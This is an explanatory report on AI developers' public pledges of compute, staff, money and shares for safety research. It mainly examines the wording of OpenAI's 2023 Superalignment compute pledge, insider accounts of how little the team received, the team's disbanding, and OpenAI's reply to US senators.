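# AI developers' pledges of compute, staff and money for safety research, and whether they were kept

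## Kinds of resource pledge and the terms needed to judge them

AI developers have promised computing power, staff, money and company shares for AI safety research. A resource pledge is a public promise to devote a stated amount or proportion of such resources to safety. In the best-known example, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Ten months later, in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team it had founded for that work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to the promised amount.

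One of those people added that the team never had clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. Without an agreed calculation, honest people with full access to the company's records could disagree about whether it kept the pledge.

### Compute and its uses

Compute is computing power for training, testing and running AI. It comes from specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one chip working for one hour. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert them into equivalents of one chip, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

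Safety researchers need compute because much of what they learn comes from experiments on models. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI researchers in general think up ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests. In safety work, for example, OpenAI's 2023 plan was to deliberately train some models to misbehave and see whether the team's detection methods caught them. The team also hoped to build an automated researcher for alignment (the work of getting AI systems to follow human intent) and scale it up with "vast amounts of compute".

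Tadepalli borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a team that loses half its compute progresses at 0.5^0.45, or about 73 percent, of its earlier rate. It would need roughly three-quarters more labour to make up the loss. Greenblatt's exponents describe AI software in general, so they illustrate how losing compute could slow safety research but don't measure the size of the effect. Some safety work also needs little compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has cautioned that safety research usually takes less compute than training a frontier model, so a compute share does not represent the whole effort.

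A developer uses its chips for several purposes. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their compute. In their illustrative split, a company spends 19 percent on serving customers and 4 percent on safeguards, the systems that detect or block misuse of models already in use. It spends 64 percent on capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able and covers both training new models and the experiments on algorithms and data that precede training. Other research takes 4 percent, and about 7 percent sits idle because chips are spare, broken or newly installed.

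These uses compete. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a developer divides a committed stock of compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. According to Kahn, OpenAI's leaders reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for additional "flex" capacity between reviews. A pledge is in effect an advance, public claim on a developer's compute budget.

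Dean and Larsen's figures also show why a safety share can't be interpreted without knowing what it is a share of. If all the non-capabilities research in their example is safety research, it takes 4 percent of the company's compute, but about 6 percent of its research compute (4 parts in 68). Counting safeguards as safety doubles safety's share of the company's compute to 8 percent, without any change in how the compute is used. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development in a week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The same work's share of all Anthropic's compute, including what customers used, was necessarily smaller.

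### Four kinds of pledge

Some pledges promise a share of a resource, as OpenAI did when it pledged a fifth of its compute. A company could also pledge a share of its research budget. Such a pledge can be very large, but it is the hardest kind for outsiders to track, because both the amount provided and the total are recorded in the company's internal accounts.

A developer can also pledge staff, either as a number of people or as a dedicated team. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI pledged both compute and a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. It gave no headcount. Outsiders can often tell from job titles and the names on papers that a team exists, but not whether it has the chips to do its work.

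A pledge of a fixed sum of money is simpler to judge. If a developer promises 10 million dollars in grants to university safety researchers, readers don't need to know the developer's total spending to check whether it kept the pledge, and the recipients are outside the company and can confirm what they received. But a fixed sum becomes a smaller share of a company's spending as the company grows.

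The remaining kind of pledge is a stake in the company itself. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. Park (2026), in *Anthropic Pledges 5% of Its Shares to a Public Benefit Fund*, noted that the initial reports left open the fund's value, its manager, what it would finance and when the shares would move. Without those details, nobody can tell whether any of the money will reach safety research. A stake's value also rises and falls with the company's, and its percentage can change. If a company with 100 shares gives 5 to a fund and later issues 25 more, the fund's stake falls from 5 percent to 4 percent.

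### Six items that make a pledge checkable

Outsiders can check a pledge only if the company has specified six things:

1. the resource;
2. the total of which the pledge is a share;
3. the date that fixes that total;
4. the period of delivery;
5. the recipient, or the work that qualifies;
6. who checks.

A sum of money needs no total and no date to fix one. A share needs all six.

Halden is an invented developer that, on 1 January 2027, owns or has contracted for 100,000 identical chips. Of these, 60,000 are running, including 40,000 used for research. The number it owns or has under contract doubles every year. Halden promises that in each year from 2027 to 2030 it will give its alignment team the use of chips equal to 10 percent of those it owned or had under contract on 1 January 2027, and that an outside auditor will publish the amount delivered. Halden therefore owes the team the use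 of 10,000 chips, all year, for four years, or about 88 million GPU-hours a year.

| Item | Halden's wording | What Halden could do, and still claim success, if it left the item out |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The use of chips | Assign 10 percent of its staff to alignment and give them hardly any chips |
| Total | Chips it owned or had under contract | Take 10 percent of running chips (6,000) or of research chips (4,000) |
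| Date | 1 January 2027 | Use the total of January 2026, when it had 50,000 chips, and deliver 5,000 |
| Period | Each year from 2027 to 2030 | Deliver 10,000 chips for one year only, at a time of its choosing |
| Recipient | The alignment team | Count the misuse filters on its chatbot, or tests it would have run anyway |
| Checker | An outside auditor, who publishes the amount | Announce that it kept the pledge and release no figures |

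The date matters especially because the industry grows so fast. By January 2030 Halden has 800,000 chips, and the 10,000 it owes have fallen from a tenth of its secured total to 1.25 percent, even though it has kept its pledge throughout. A reader who remembered only "10 percent for alignment" would expect 80,000. At the start, the team's share of the chips in use is higher than 10 percent, because "secured" includes chips that suppliers have yet to deliver. In January 2027 its 10,000 chips are a sixth of those Halden has running.

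Even when a company states its total compute, what belongs in that total can be disputed. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer their models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run them on their own machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats it as debatable whether this capacity belongs to the developer, which earns revenue from it but may be unable to move it to research. The two companies also account for these sales differently: Anthropic books all the revenue and pays for the compute, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, booked 20 percent of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Two developers with the same number of chips on safety research could therefore report different shares, each using a defensible method.

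### The boundary of safety research

The qualifying work is probably the hardest of the six items to define. Safety research is work to understand, align or oversee AI systems, but companies differ on what it includes. In 2023, OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts on current models, including those against misuse, disinformation and bias. Another developer might count all of that as safety research, along with pre-release testing and work to make models reliable.

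Counting safeguards can change the share of compute credited to safety more than any other choice of definition, because safeguards run whenever the model runs. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for new monitoring it introduced in August 2026. With an overhead of 20 percent, monitoring uses one-sixth of the total GPU-hours, including those spent on monitoring itself. This compute does serve safety, but a developer that counted it towards a research pledge could come close to a fifth without running any new experiments on how to align more capable systems.

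Some research also serves both safety and product development. OpenAI's 2023 plan aimed, among other things, to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge alone. This method helps people oversee a powerful model, but it also supplies a training signal on difficult tasks, which a company needs to build a more capable product. Reliability work overlaps in the same way, since a model that follows instructions faithfully is easier both to control and to sell. A single test before release may also reveal both a dangerous behaviour and an ordinary defect.

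Dean and Larsen are strict about such cases. They count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also benefits safety, though they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err on the strict side, and they judge the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect metric. They want a definition that still works when companies try to reframe their activities, and they note that simply counting all of a company's work as capabilities would meet that requirement.

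Both pairs wrote to limit how fast AI advances, and for that purpose it is safer to count too much research as capabilities than too little. A company with a safety pledge to fulfil has the opposite incentive. Suppose that a tenth of the capabilities research in Dean and Larsen's example also has some safety purpose. If the company counts that tenth as safety, its safety share of all compute rises from 4 percent to more than 10 percent, even though it runs the same jobs as before. A pledge that names a team avoids part of this problem, since a team's compute use is easier to log than the purpose of a job, but it leaves out safety work done elsewhere in the company.

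### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A reader can work out from a pledge's wording what the company owes and which of the six items it left open. The most direct witnesses to whether the company delivered are insiders, who know which requests for chips their managers refused. But insiders may not know the company's full total, and some leave with a grievance. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares, so outsiders cannot judge each source's credibility. Staff counts are easier to get, and they are good evidence of a team's existence and rough size but not of its compute. A team's closure does not prove that its members stopped the work, since a company may reassign them.

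Only the company holds the logs needed to calculate a share of compute. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic regards compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development, which makes disclosure more promising for compute than for vaguer measures of effort. The company still chooses the definition used and the week measured. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams.

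An outside assessor can have access to evidence that the public does not see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had a high level of access to Anthropic and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore have to trust the assessor's judgement, which is much better than having to trust the company's.

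Published research proves that some work took place and lets other scientists judge its quality. It leaves out anything the company kept private, and the number of papers is a poor measure of the compute used to produce them. For pledges of money, grant records can identify recipients and amounts, but they do not cover what a developer spends in-house. For pledges of shares, corporate filings can establish who owns a stake and on what legal terms, but not what a fund will later do with the proceeds.

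Economic models can be used to estimate whether a given share would be worth promising. In Gan's baseline, if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51 percent. If the risk is 25 percent, the same move cuts it to 14 percent. The starting risks and the rate at which safety research reduces them are assumptions. Such models can inform the size of a pledge, but they provide no evidence that any company has kept one.

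## What the text of OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge committed it to

OpenAI stated its pledge twice in its announcement of 5 July 2023. In the opening paragraph, it wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it gave a fuller version, pledging "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to working out how to align superintelligence. It then called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment.

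Judged by the six items, this wording is fairly specific. The resource is compute, and the words "to date" fix the total as what OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023. The period is four years, with no schedule for using the compute within it. The recipient is a research problem, and compute used on a problem is harder to record than compute used by a team. OpenAI did not name anyone to check the pledge or say how much compute it had secured, which a checker would need to know first.

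The company accepted some accountability for the result of the research. It wrote in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that the solution worked. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, went a little further that July in a podcast interview, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He said the team would have to tell the public if it missed its four-year goal. He also wanted independent auditors to assess AI systems, because he said developers can easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe. Neither he nor the announcement proposed a similar check on the compute.

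### A fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023

In the same interview, Leike defined "secured to date" as everything OpenAI had access to at that moment, plus everything for which it had placed purchase orders. He gave the same definition a little later to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Under this definition, the total is fixed and excludes anything OpenAI ordered after the announcement.

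Filan asked whether Leike expected to keep the same proportion as new compute came in. Leike said it depended on how things went. The researchers might need much less than promised, or a lot more and "have to go back and ask for more". If the pledge had already covered a fifth of all future compute, they would have had much less reason to ask.

Many people nevertheless thought OpenAI had pledged a fifth of all its compute. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute it "has secured over the next four years", and its headline said the effort would use a fifth of the company's computing power. The newspaper had left out the words "to date", so the four years seem to be the period in which OpenAI would acquire the compute rather than the period in which it would dedicate it to the effort. OpenAI's own word order makes this mistake easy. Wiblin,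 too, said in the introduction to his interview that OpenAI would give 20 percent of its computational resources to the project.

Wiblin put a listener's question to Leike, asking whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than its investment in alignment. Wiblin added that a fifth of the compute secured so far might be small compared with the totals of later years. Leike didn't dispute this. He thought the pledge should be compared with other investments in alignment, and said it was much more than a threefold increase by that measure. That is a fair way to describe a research budget, but it doesn't show whether alignment would keep up with capabilities.

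Leike also told Filan that the number had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that if it had been much larger, people could have questioned whether the company could deliver it and still train frontier models. So he apparently considered a fifth realistic. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, later told him that it never had been, according to an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

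The *New Yorker* put the potential value of the promised compute at more than a billion dollars, which would make the whole stock of compute it came from worth more than five billion. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* reported that Leike, at the launch, called the pledge the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research until then.

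### How much, and in which year

Even if the pledge is read as a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023, it is unclear how much OpenAI had to provide each year. Kahn's article in Fortune (2024) lists three possibilities: 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

An invented example shows how much these differ. Suppose that the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023 yields 100 units of compute a year, all of it running from the start, and that the company's total compute triples every year. The last column shows what OpenAI would have owed if it had promised a fifth of its total compute each year.

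| Year of the pledge | All compute | 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% of the 2023 stock each year | Mostly in the last year | 20% of current compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| 2024–25 | 300 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 60 |
| 2025–26 | 900 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 180 |
| 2026–27 | 2,700 | 20 | 5 | 74 | 540 |
| Four years | 4,000 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 800 |
| Share of four years' compute | 100% | 2% | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |

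The popular understanding of the pledge implies ten times as much compute as the most generous interpretation of its text, and forty times as much as the least generous. Most of that difference arises in the later years. In the first year, a fifth of the 2023 stock and a fifth of current compute are both 20 units, so a company intending to honour either one would have had to give up a fifth of its compute almost at once. By the fourth year, 20 units are less than 1 percent of the total.

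The figures of 20 and 5 units a year differ because "compute" can mean either capacity, such as a number of chips, or a quantity of work, such as a number of GPU-hours. If OpenAI sets aside a fifth of its capacity for four years, the researchers get 20 units a year, or 80 in all. If it takes a fifth of one year's output and spreads that over four years, they get 5 units a year, or 20 in all. Leike's definition seems to fit capacity better, since what a company has access to or on order is mostly machines. But a company that rents its compute may have ordered a fixed number of hours, so the definition doesn't quite rule out the smaller figure.

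The research plan gives some support for delivering almost all the compute in the last year, though this sounds like an evasion. Leike told Filan that he wanted to have good candidate techniques after two years and to have mostly finished the automated alignment researcher after three. Running many copies of that system would take the most compute, and the team had to build it first. He also said the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to use its allocation wisely. A sensible manager might therefore have planned for compute use to rise steeply.

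A rise from 2 units to 74 is harder to defend. The team had to find its techniques by experiment in the early years, and a shortage of compute then would make it less likely to have an automated researcher to run in the fourth. OpenAI also wrote, in the present tense, that it was "dedicating" the compute, which fits poorly with providing most of it three years later. But the text sets no minimum for any year, so even this schedule would satisfy the pledge.

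OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team ten months into the first year. By then, the company would have owed about 17 units in the example at 20 units a year, about 4 at 5 units a year, and fewer than 2 on the back-loaded schedule. People who worked on or closely with the team told the *New Yorker* that it received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. That is well short of either even schedule and about what the back-loaded one would require. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety commitments, similarly wrote in August 2024 that the literal commitment might not oblige OpenAI to give safety any compute until 2027, but that the company had violated its spirit by denying the team both compute and a plan for when it would come.

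It is also unclear whether OpenAI promised to use the compute or only to keep it available. Leike told Filan that the commitment assured the researchers that "there will be compute to do this", and he acknowledged that they might not need all of it. That sounds like a budget they could draw on. If so, low use wouldn't by itself break the promise, because the researchers might not have been ready to use more. If OpenAI refused a well-founded request, that would be much stronger evidence that it had broken the promise.

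### One team, one problem, or all safety work

The opening paragraph of the announcement supports the view that OpenAI promised the compute to the Superalignment team. It introduces the team and dedicates the compute to "this effort" in a single sentence, and most readers would take "this effort" to mean the team. But in a fuller statement of the pledge, OpenAI dedicated the compute to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment, and it added in the next sentence that many teams should contribute.

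Leike's interviews also suggest that the compute was not pledged only to his team. He first told Filan that it was for "this effort", then corrected himself: "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". When Wiblin suggested that such a new team must have an extremely high amount of compute per person, Leike replied that this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and another team that was good at scaling might then spend much of the compute on it. He said this in the summer of 2023, long before anyone accused OpenAI of breaking the pledge, so it is unlikely to be an excuse.

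The same sources are evidence that the pledge did not cover all of OpenAI's safety work. The announcement distinguished the team's research from efforts to make current models safer, and Leike made the same distinction to Wiblin. He said that fixing jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) and monitoring for abuse would continue as part of the work on ChatGPT, while his team worked on alignment problems "that we don't really have yet".

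Leike told Filan that aligning OpenAI's current models had become a large project spread over many teams, with probably more than a hundred people and perhaps hundreds. The Superalignment team had about 20. If compute for the larger project counted toward the pledge, OpenAI could meet some or all of it with work it was already doing to improve its products. Some people confused the two kinds of work from the start. AIwire reported that the new team would focus on improving the safety of current models like ChatGPT, although OpenAI had described that as separate work.

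Even if only work on superintelligence alignment counts toward the pledge, it is unclear which compute that includes. OpenAI expected the contributing teams to take new methods as far as deployment. Leike hoped that his team's techniques would help align GPT-5, then a future model, and he wanted to use that to test the quality of the research. If OpenAI had trained a commercial model with one of those techniques, it could have argued that some of the training compute went to scaling up an alignment method, and a critic could have answered that OpenAI would have trained the model anyway. The announcement contains no rule for settling such a dispute.

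### The senators' question and OpenAI's answer

On 22 July 2024, two months after Kahn's article appeared, US senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In the letter, which the Office of Senator Schatz (2024) published, they first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety".

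The senators cited both the announcement and Kahn's article in a footnote, but their question changed the announcement's terms. They left out "secured to date", so they asked about a share of all of OpenAI's compute rather than a share of a fixed stock, and they replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety. OpenAI could also easily avoid giving a number, because the senators asked what percentage of its compute actually went to safety research only if the answer was no. If the answer was yes, they asked it to describe the steps it was taking.

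OpenAI answered yes in a reply sent on 31 July and signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. The company wrote that in July 2023 it had promised AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" over several years. It added that it had "always intended" the pledge to cover safety work throughout OpenAI rather than a single team, and that it was still upholding it. OpenAI gave no figure for the compute it had delivered. Altman repeated the main point in a post on X on 1 August, which NDTV reproduced.

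| Item | Announcement, July 2023 | Senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's reply, July 2024 | Altman's post, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 20% | 20% | At least 20% | At least 20% |
| Total | Compute secured | OpenAI's computing resources | Computing resources secured | "The computing resources" |
| Date of the total | 5 July 2023 ("to date") | None | July 2023 ("had secured") | None |
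| Period | The next four years | None | "A multi-year period" | None |
| Recipient | Superintelligence alignment | Research on AI safety | AI safety, across the company | Safety efforts across the company |
| Checker | None | None | None | None |

In OpenAI's reply to the senators, only the tense of "had secured" indicates that the pledge was for a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, not a share of all its compute. Readers who already knew the announcement would understand this, but few others would. NDTV, for example, reported that OpenAI would uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources. Stein-Perlman had noted in May 2024 that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, and he called the reply's wording close to the most misleading way of saying so. OpenAI could have corrected the senators' mistake about the total but did not.

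His more serious charge concerned who was to receive the compute. He called the reply "straightforward gaslighting", since as far as he knew everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for Superalignment. An X user objected to Altman's post on similar grounds and drafted a correction to appear beneath it. The draft, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), describes the original commitment as being to the effort led by Sutskever and Leike, not to safety work in general.

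Stein-Perlman later corrected part of his charge after rereading the full sentence in the announcement. He accepted that OpenAI had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment, not to the Superalignment team. He still thought this excluded near-term safety work, such as much of what OpenAI's safety systems team did. His corrected view fits the evidence best. OpenAI was right that it had never promised the compute to a single team, and Leike had said so publicly a year earlier. But nothing in the announcement extends the pledge to safety efforts across the company, and OpenAI's claim that it had "always" intended this conflicts with how it described the work in 2023.

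### What could still happen before July 2027

The four years end in July 2027, or "by mid-2027" as Leike put it to Filan. OpenAI appears to have published no account in 2025 or 2026 of how much compute it has delivered. Its announcement was still online in September 2026 with the original wording. The company disputed one claim in the *New Yorker* investigation, that it had reserved better hardware for profitable work, but that dispute is about which chips the team received and doesn't establish how much of the pledge remains.

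The pledge is easy to confuse with the 20 percent overhead of OpenAI's new safety monitoring, which Constantin reported in August 2026. This monitoring isn't research on aligning superintelligence, so it shouldn't count under the 2023 wording. It probably could count under the wording of the 2024 reply, and the effect would be large. Suppose that in the fourth year of the invented example, the jobs OpenAI monitors use 540 of its 2,700 units, including the monitoring. At an overhead of 20 percent, the monitoring uses 90 of those units, which is more than the 80 OpenAI would owe over all four years under the more generous interpretation of the 2023 stock.

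Growth in compute has also made the original promise much easier to keep. If the company in the example had delivered only 2 units in each of the first three years, it could still deliver the remaining 74 in the fourth by using about 2.7 percent of that year's compute. For comparison, Anthropic estimated that safety used about 6 percent of its research compute, rather than its total compute, in one week of July 2026. OpenAI could therefore still keep the literal promise even if it had neglected it for three years. To show that it had kept it, OpenAI would need to publish how much compute it had secured by 5 July 2023 and how much it has since used for aligning superintelligence.

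## What insiders say OpenAI's Superalignment team received

OpenAI has published no figures for the compute it gave the Superalignment team, so outsiders know about it mainly from people who worked there. Most of them spoke anonymously, either to Kahn in May 2024 or to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for their April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained about compute under his own name.

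According to passages from Farrow and Marantz's reporting that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman had talked of endowing a prize, but in the spring of 2023 he argued for a team inside OpenAI instead. Leike told the two reporters that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". The pledge could therefore help keep researchers as soon as OpenAI announced it, whether or not the chips had arrived.

### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

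Kahn's sources said the team got its compute from OpenAI's regular quarterly budget, so OpenAI seems never to have set aside the promised 20 percent. Without a reserve to draw on as its projects grew, the team had to compete for compute in the ordinary way. It lasted ten months, long enough for about three quarterly reviews, and none brought its share close to 20 percent.

According to Kahn's sources, senior managers also routinely rejected the team's requests for extra "flex" compute between reviews. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, relayed the refusals to the team, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. A few days earlier, according to OODA Loop, a person from the team had told TechCrunch that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, which kept the team from doing its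 work.

These refusals are stronger evidence than the low allocation because they show that the team repeatedly asked for chips and didn't get them. The low allocation alone could have meant that the researchers had little use for more, since Leike had said in 2023 that they might need less than OpenAI had promised.

But Kahn's article doesn't report how large the requests were or how often managers turned down other teams. If chips were scarce and most flex requests failed, the refusals would be evidence of a general shortage rather than neglect of safety in particular. A shortage would help explain the refusals but wouldn't fully excuse them, because OpenAI had publicly promised this team compute.

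The lack of an agreed way to calculate the 20 percent probably made refusals easier, because Leike could hardly go into a quarterly review with a figure that management had already agreed it owed.

The team did complete some research. In December 2023 it released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one, a stand-in for people overseeing machines smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Kahn doesn't describe those ideas, so it is hard to judge how much compute they would have needed.

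### One to two percent of which total

Kahn's sources gave no number. Farrow and Marantz, citing four people, put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of "the company's compute." In that sentence, they don't date the total or say whether it means the chips OpenAI was running, all those it had secured, or only those it used for research. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the two percentages may be shares of different totals.

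A hypothetical company shows how much this could matter. By July 2023 it has secured 100,000 identical chips and is running 60,000 of them. By May 2024 it has secured 300,000 and is running 150,000. If it owes its safety team the use of a fifth of the chips it had secured by July 2023, that is 20,000 chips throughout.

| Possible meaning of "the company's compute" | Total chips | 1 to 2% of the total | As a share of the July 2023 stock |
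|---|---|---|---|
| Running in July 2023 | 60,000 | 600 to 1,200 | 0.6 to 1.2% |
| Secured by July 2023 | 100,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1 to 2% |
| Running in May 2024 | 150,000 | 1,500 to 3,000 | 1.5 to 3% |
| Secured by May 2024 | 300,000 | 3,000 to 6,000 | 3 to 6% |

The team falls far short of 20,000 chips in every row. The company's compute would have to have grown tenfold in ten months for 2 percent of the later total to equal a fifth of the July 2023 stock, and twentyfold for 1 percent to do so. The choice of total matters more if the company owed only 5 percent a year, or 5,000 chips, because the upper end of the last row would then be enough. But researchers who estimate their share of "the company's compute" are probably thinking of the machines in use around them, and on that basis the team in the example falls short of 5,000 as well.

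Kahn's sources judged the pledge against the right total, the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Their account is consistent with the one Farrow and Marantz published two years later.

The team may also have had worse chips than other teams at OpenAI. One of its researchers told Farrow and Marantz that most of its compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, summarized this as the team getting its 1 to 2 percent on the oldest hardware, omitting "most" and the fact that the detail came from one person.

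If the team received older chips, its share of OpenAI's computing power could be smaller than its share of the chips. Suppose a company has 50 old chips and 50 new ones, and each new chip does three times the work of an old one. A team with two old chips has 2 percent of the chips but only 1 percent of the computing power. It is unclear whether the four people allowed for this in their estimate.

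### Before and after the board crisis

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part in the firing, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever then left the board. According to Kahn's sources, he never came back to work, although he did not formally leave OpenAI until May 2024. Some reports said he was still leading the team remotely with Leike, but the sources said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's work and no role in directing it.

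Sutskever's absence mattered because the team had to argue for its compute. He was a co-founder of OpenAI, and Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough political capital to win those arguments. If OpenAI had guaranteed the team a fixed amount of compute, the team would have depended much less on having him there to argue for it.

Sources differ about when the team's problems getting compute began. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems worsened after the board crisis, which fits Leike's May 2024 statement about difficulties "over the past few months". One source said the problems had existed from the start.

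The disagreement is probably smaller than it sounds. Problems that worsened in November must already have existed, and all the sources agreed that the allocation was never close to 20 percent, even in the first four months, when Sutskever still had his influence. His loss of influence may explain why the team found it harder to get compute in 2024, but it can't explain why the allocation was already far below 20 percent in the autumn of 2023.

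A more innocent explanation for those first months is that a new team has to hire people and plan experiments before it can use many chips. This explanation would fail if managers were already refusing requests for compute that the team was ready to use. Kahn doesn't date the refusals, so the one source who described a shortage from the start is important, but nobody has publicly confirmed that person's account in detail.

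Farrow and Marantz report that when Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point and said the pledge had never been realistic. If this is accurate, an executive who helped decide on the team's requests had effectively conceded that OpenAI would not keep the pledge. It is unclear from the quoted passage when the conversation took place or who described it to the reporters.

Mowshowitz goes further and discusses the episode under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake", but Murati's reported remark doesn't establish that. It is better evidence that OpenAI had given up on the pledge than that it never meant to keep it, because an executive can decide that a promise was unrealistic months after the company made it, even if no one knew that at the time.

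### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. Sutskever wrote on leaving that he was confident the company would build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person) that was "both safe and beneficial". But Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they "reached a breaking point". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his posts on 17 May.

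Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Jan Leike, who co-led the team, as writing that it had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He added that it was getting harder and harder to get crucial research done.

Leike claimed less than the anonymous sources did. He wrote that his team "sometimes" struggled for compute, but he gave no percentage and didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking its pledge. He also complained about more than compute. He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and societal impact. His posts alone support the conclusion that OpenAI was underinvesting in safety, but not that it had delivered a tenth or less of what it promised.

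OpenAI no longer had a separate Superalignment team by then. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it had begun "weeks ago" to integrate the team's work more deeply with its research teams. Kahn's timeline differs. He wrote that after Leike resigned, OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

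Both accounts can be true if managers had begun to move the work before they told the staff. In that case, the two leaders' resignations can't have been the original reason for the change, and OpenAI may already have been dissolving the team while Leike was still trying to get it more compute. There is no public record of when OpenAI made the decision.

Reassigning the researchers made the pledge harder to check, though it ended neither the pledge nor their work. Until May 2024, a member of the team could compare its budget with the promised fifth. Afterwards, any compute for aligning superintelligence was spread over several teams' budgets, so an insider on one team would have seen only part of it.

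### Altman and Brockman's reply

Altman first replied that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do", and promised a longer post. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published it the next day. They wrote that they didn't yet know when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releases, and that they would accept delays. They also called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities", and argued that empirical understanding could help where no proven method existed.

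Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing models in development much more than developing theoretical approaches to making future, more powerful models safe. He was right about the emphasis, but the full text, as copied in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, also includes a promise to "keep doing safety research targeting different timescales". The contrast between testing and theory also doesn't quite fit the Superalignment team, whose December 2023 paper reported experiments.

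There is a reasonable case for Altman and Brockman's preference. Researchers who study current models can observe real failures, while methods designed for future systems may not work once those systems exist. But a company has to test its models before selling them anyway, so more testing is weaker evidence of extra investment in safety than compute for long-term research, which OpenAI had promised to fund.

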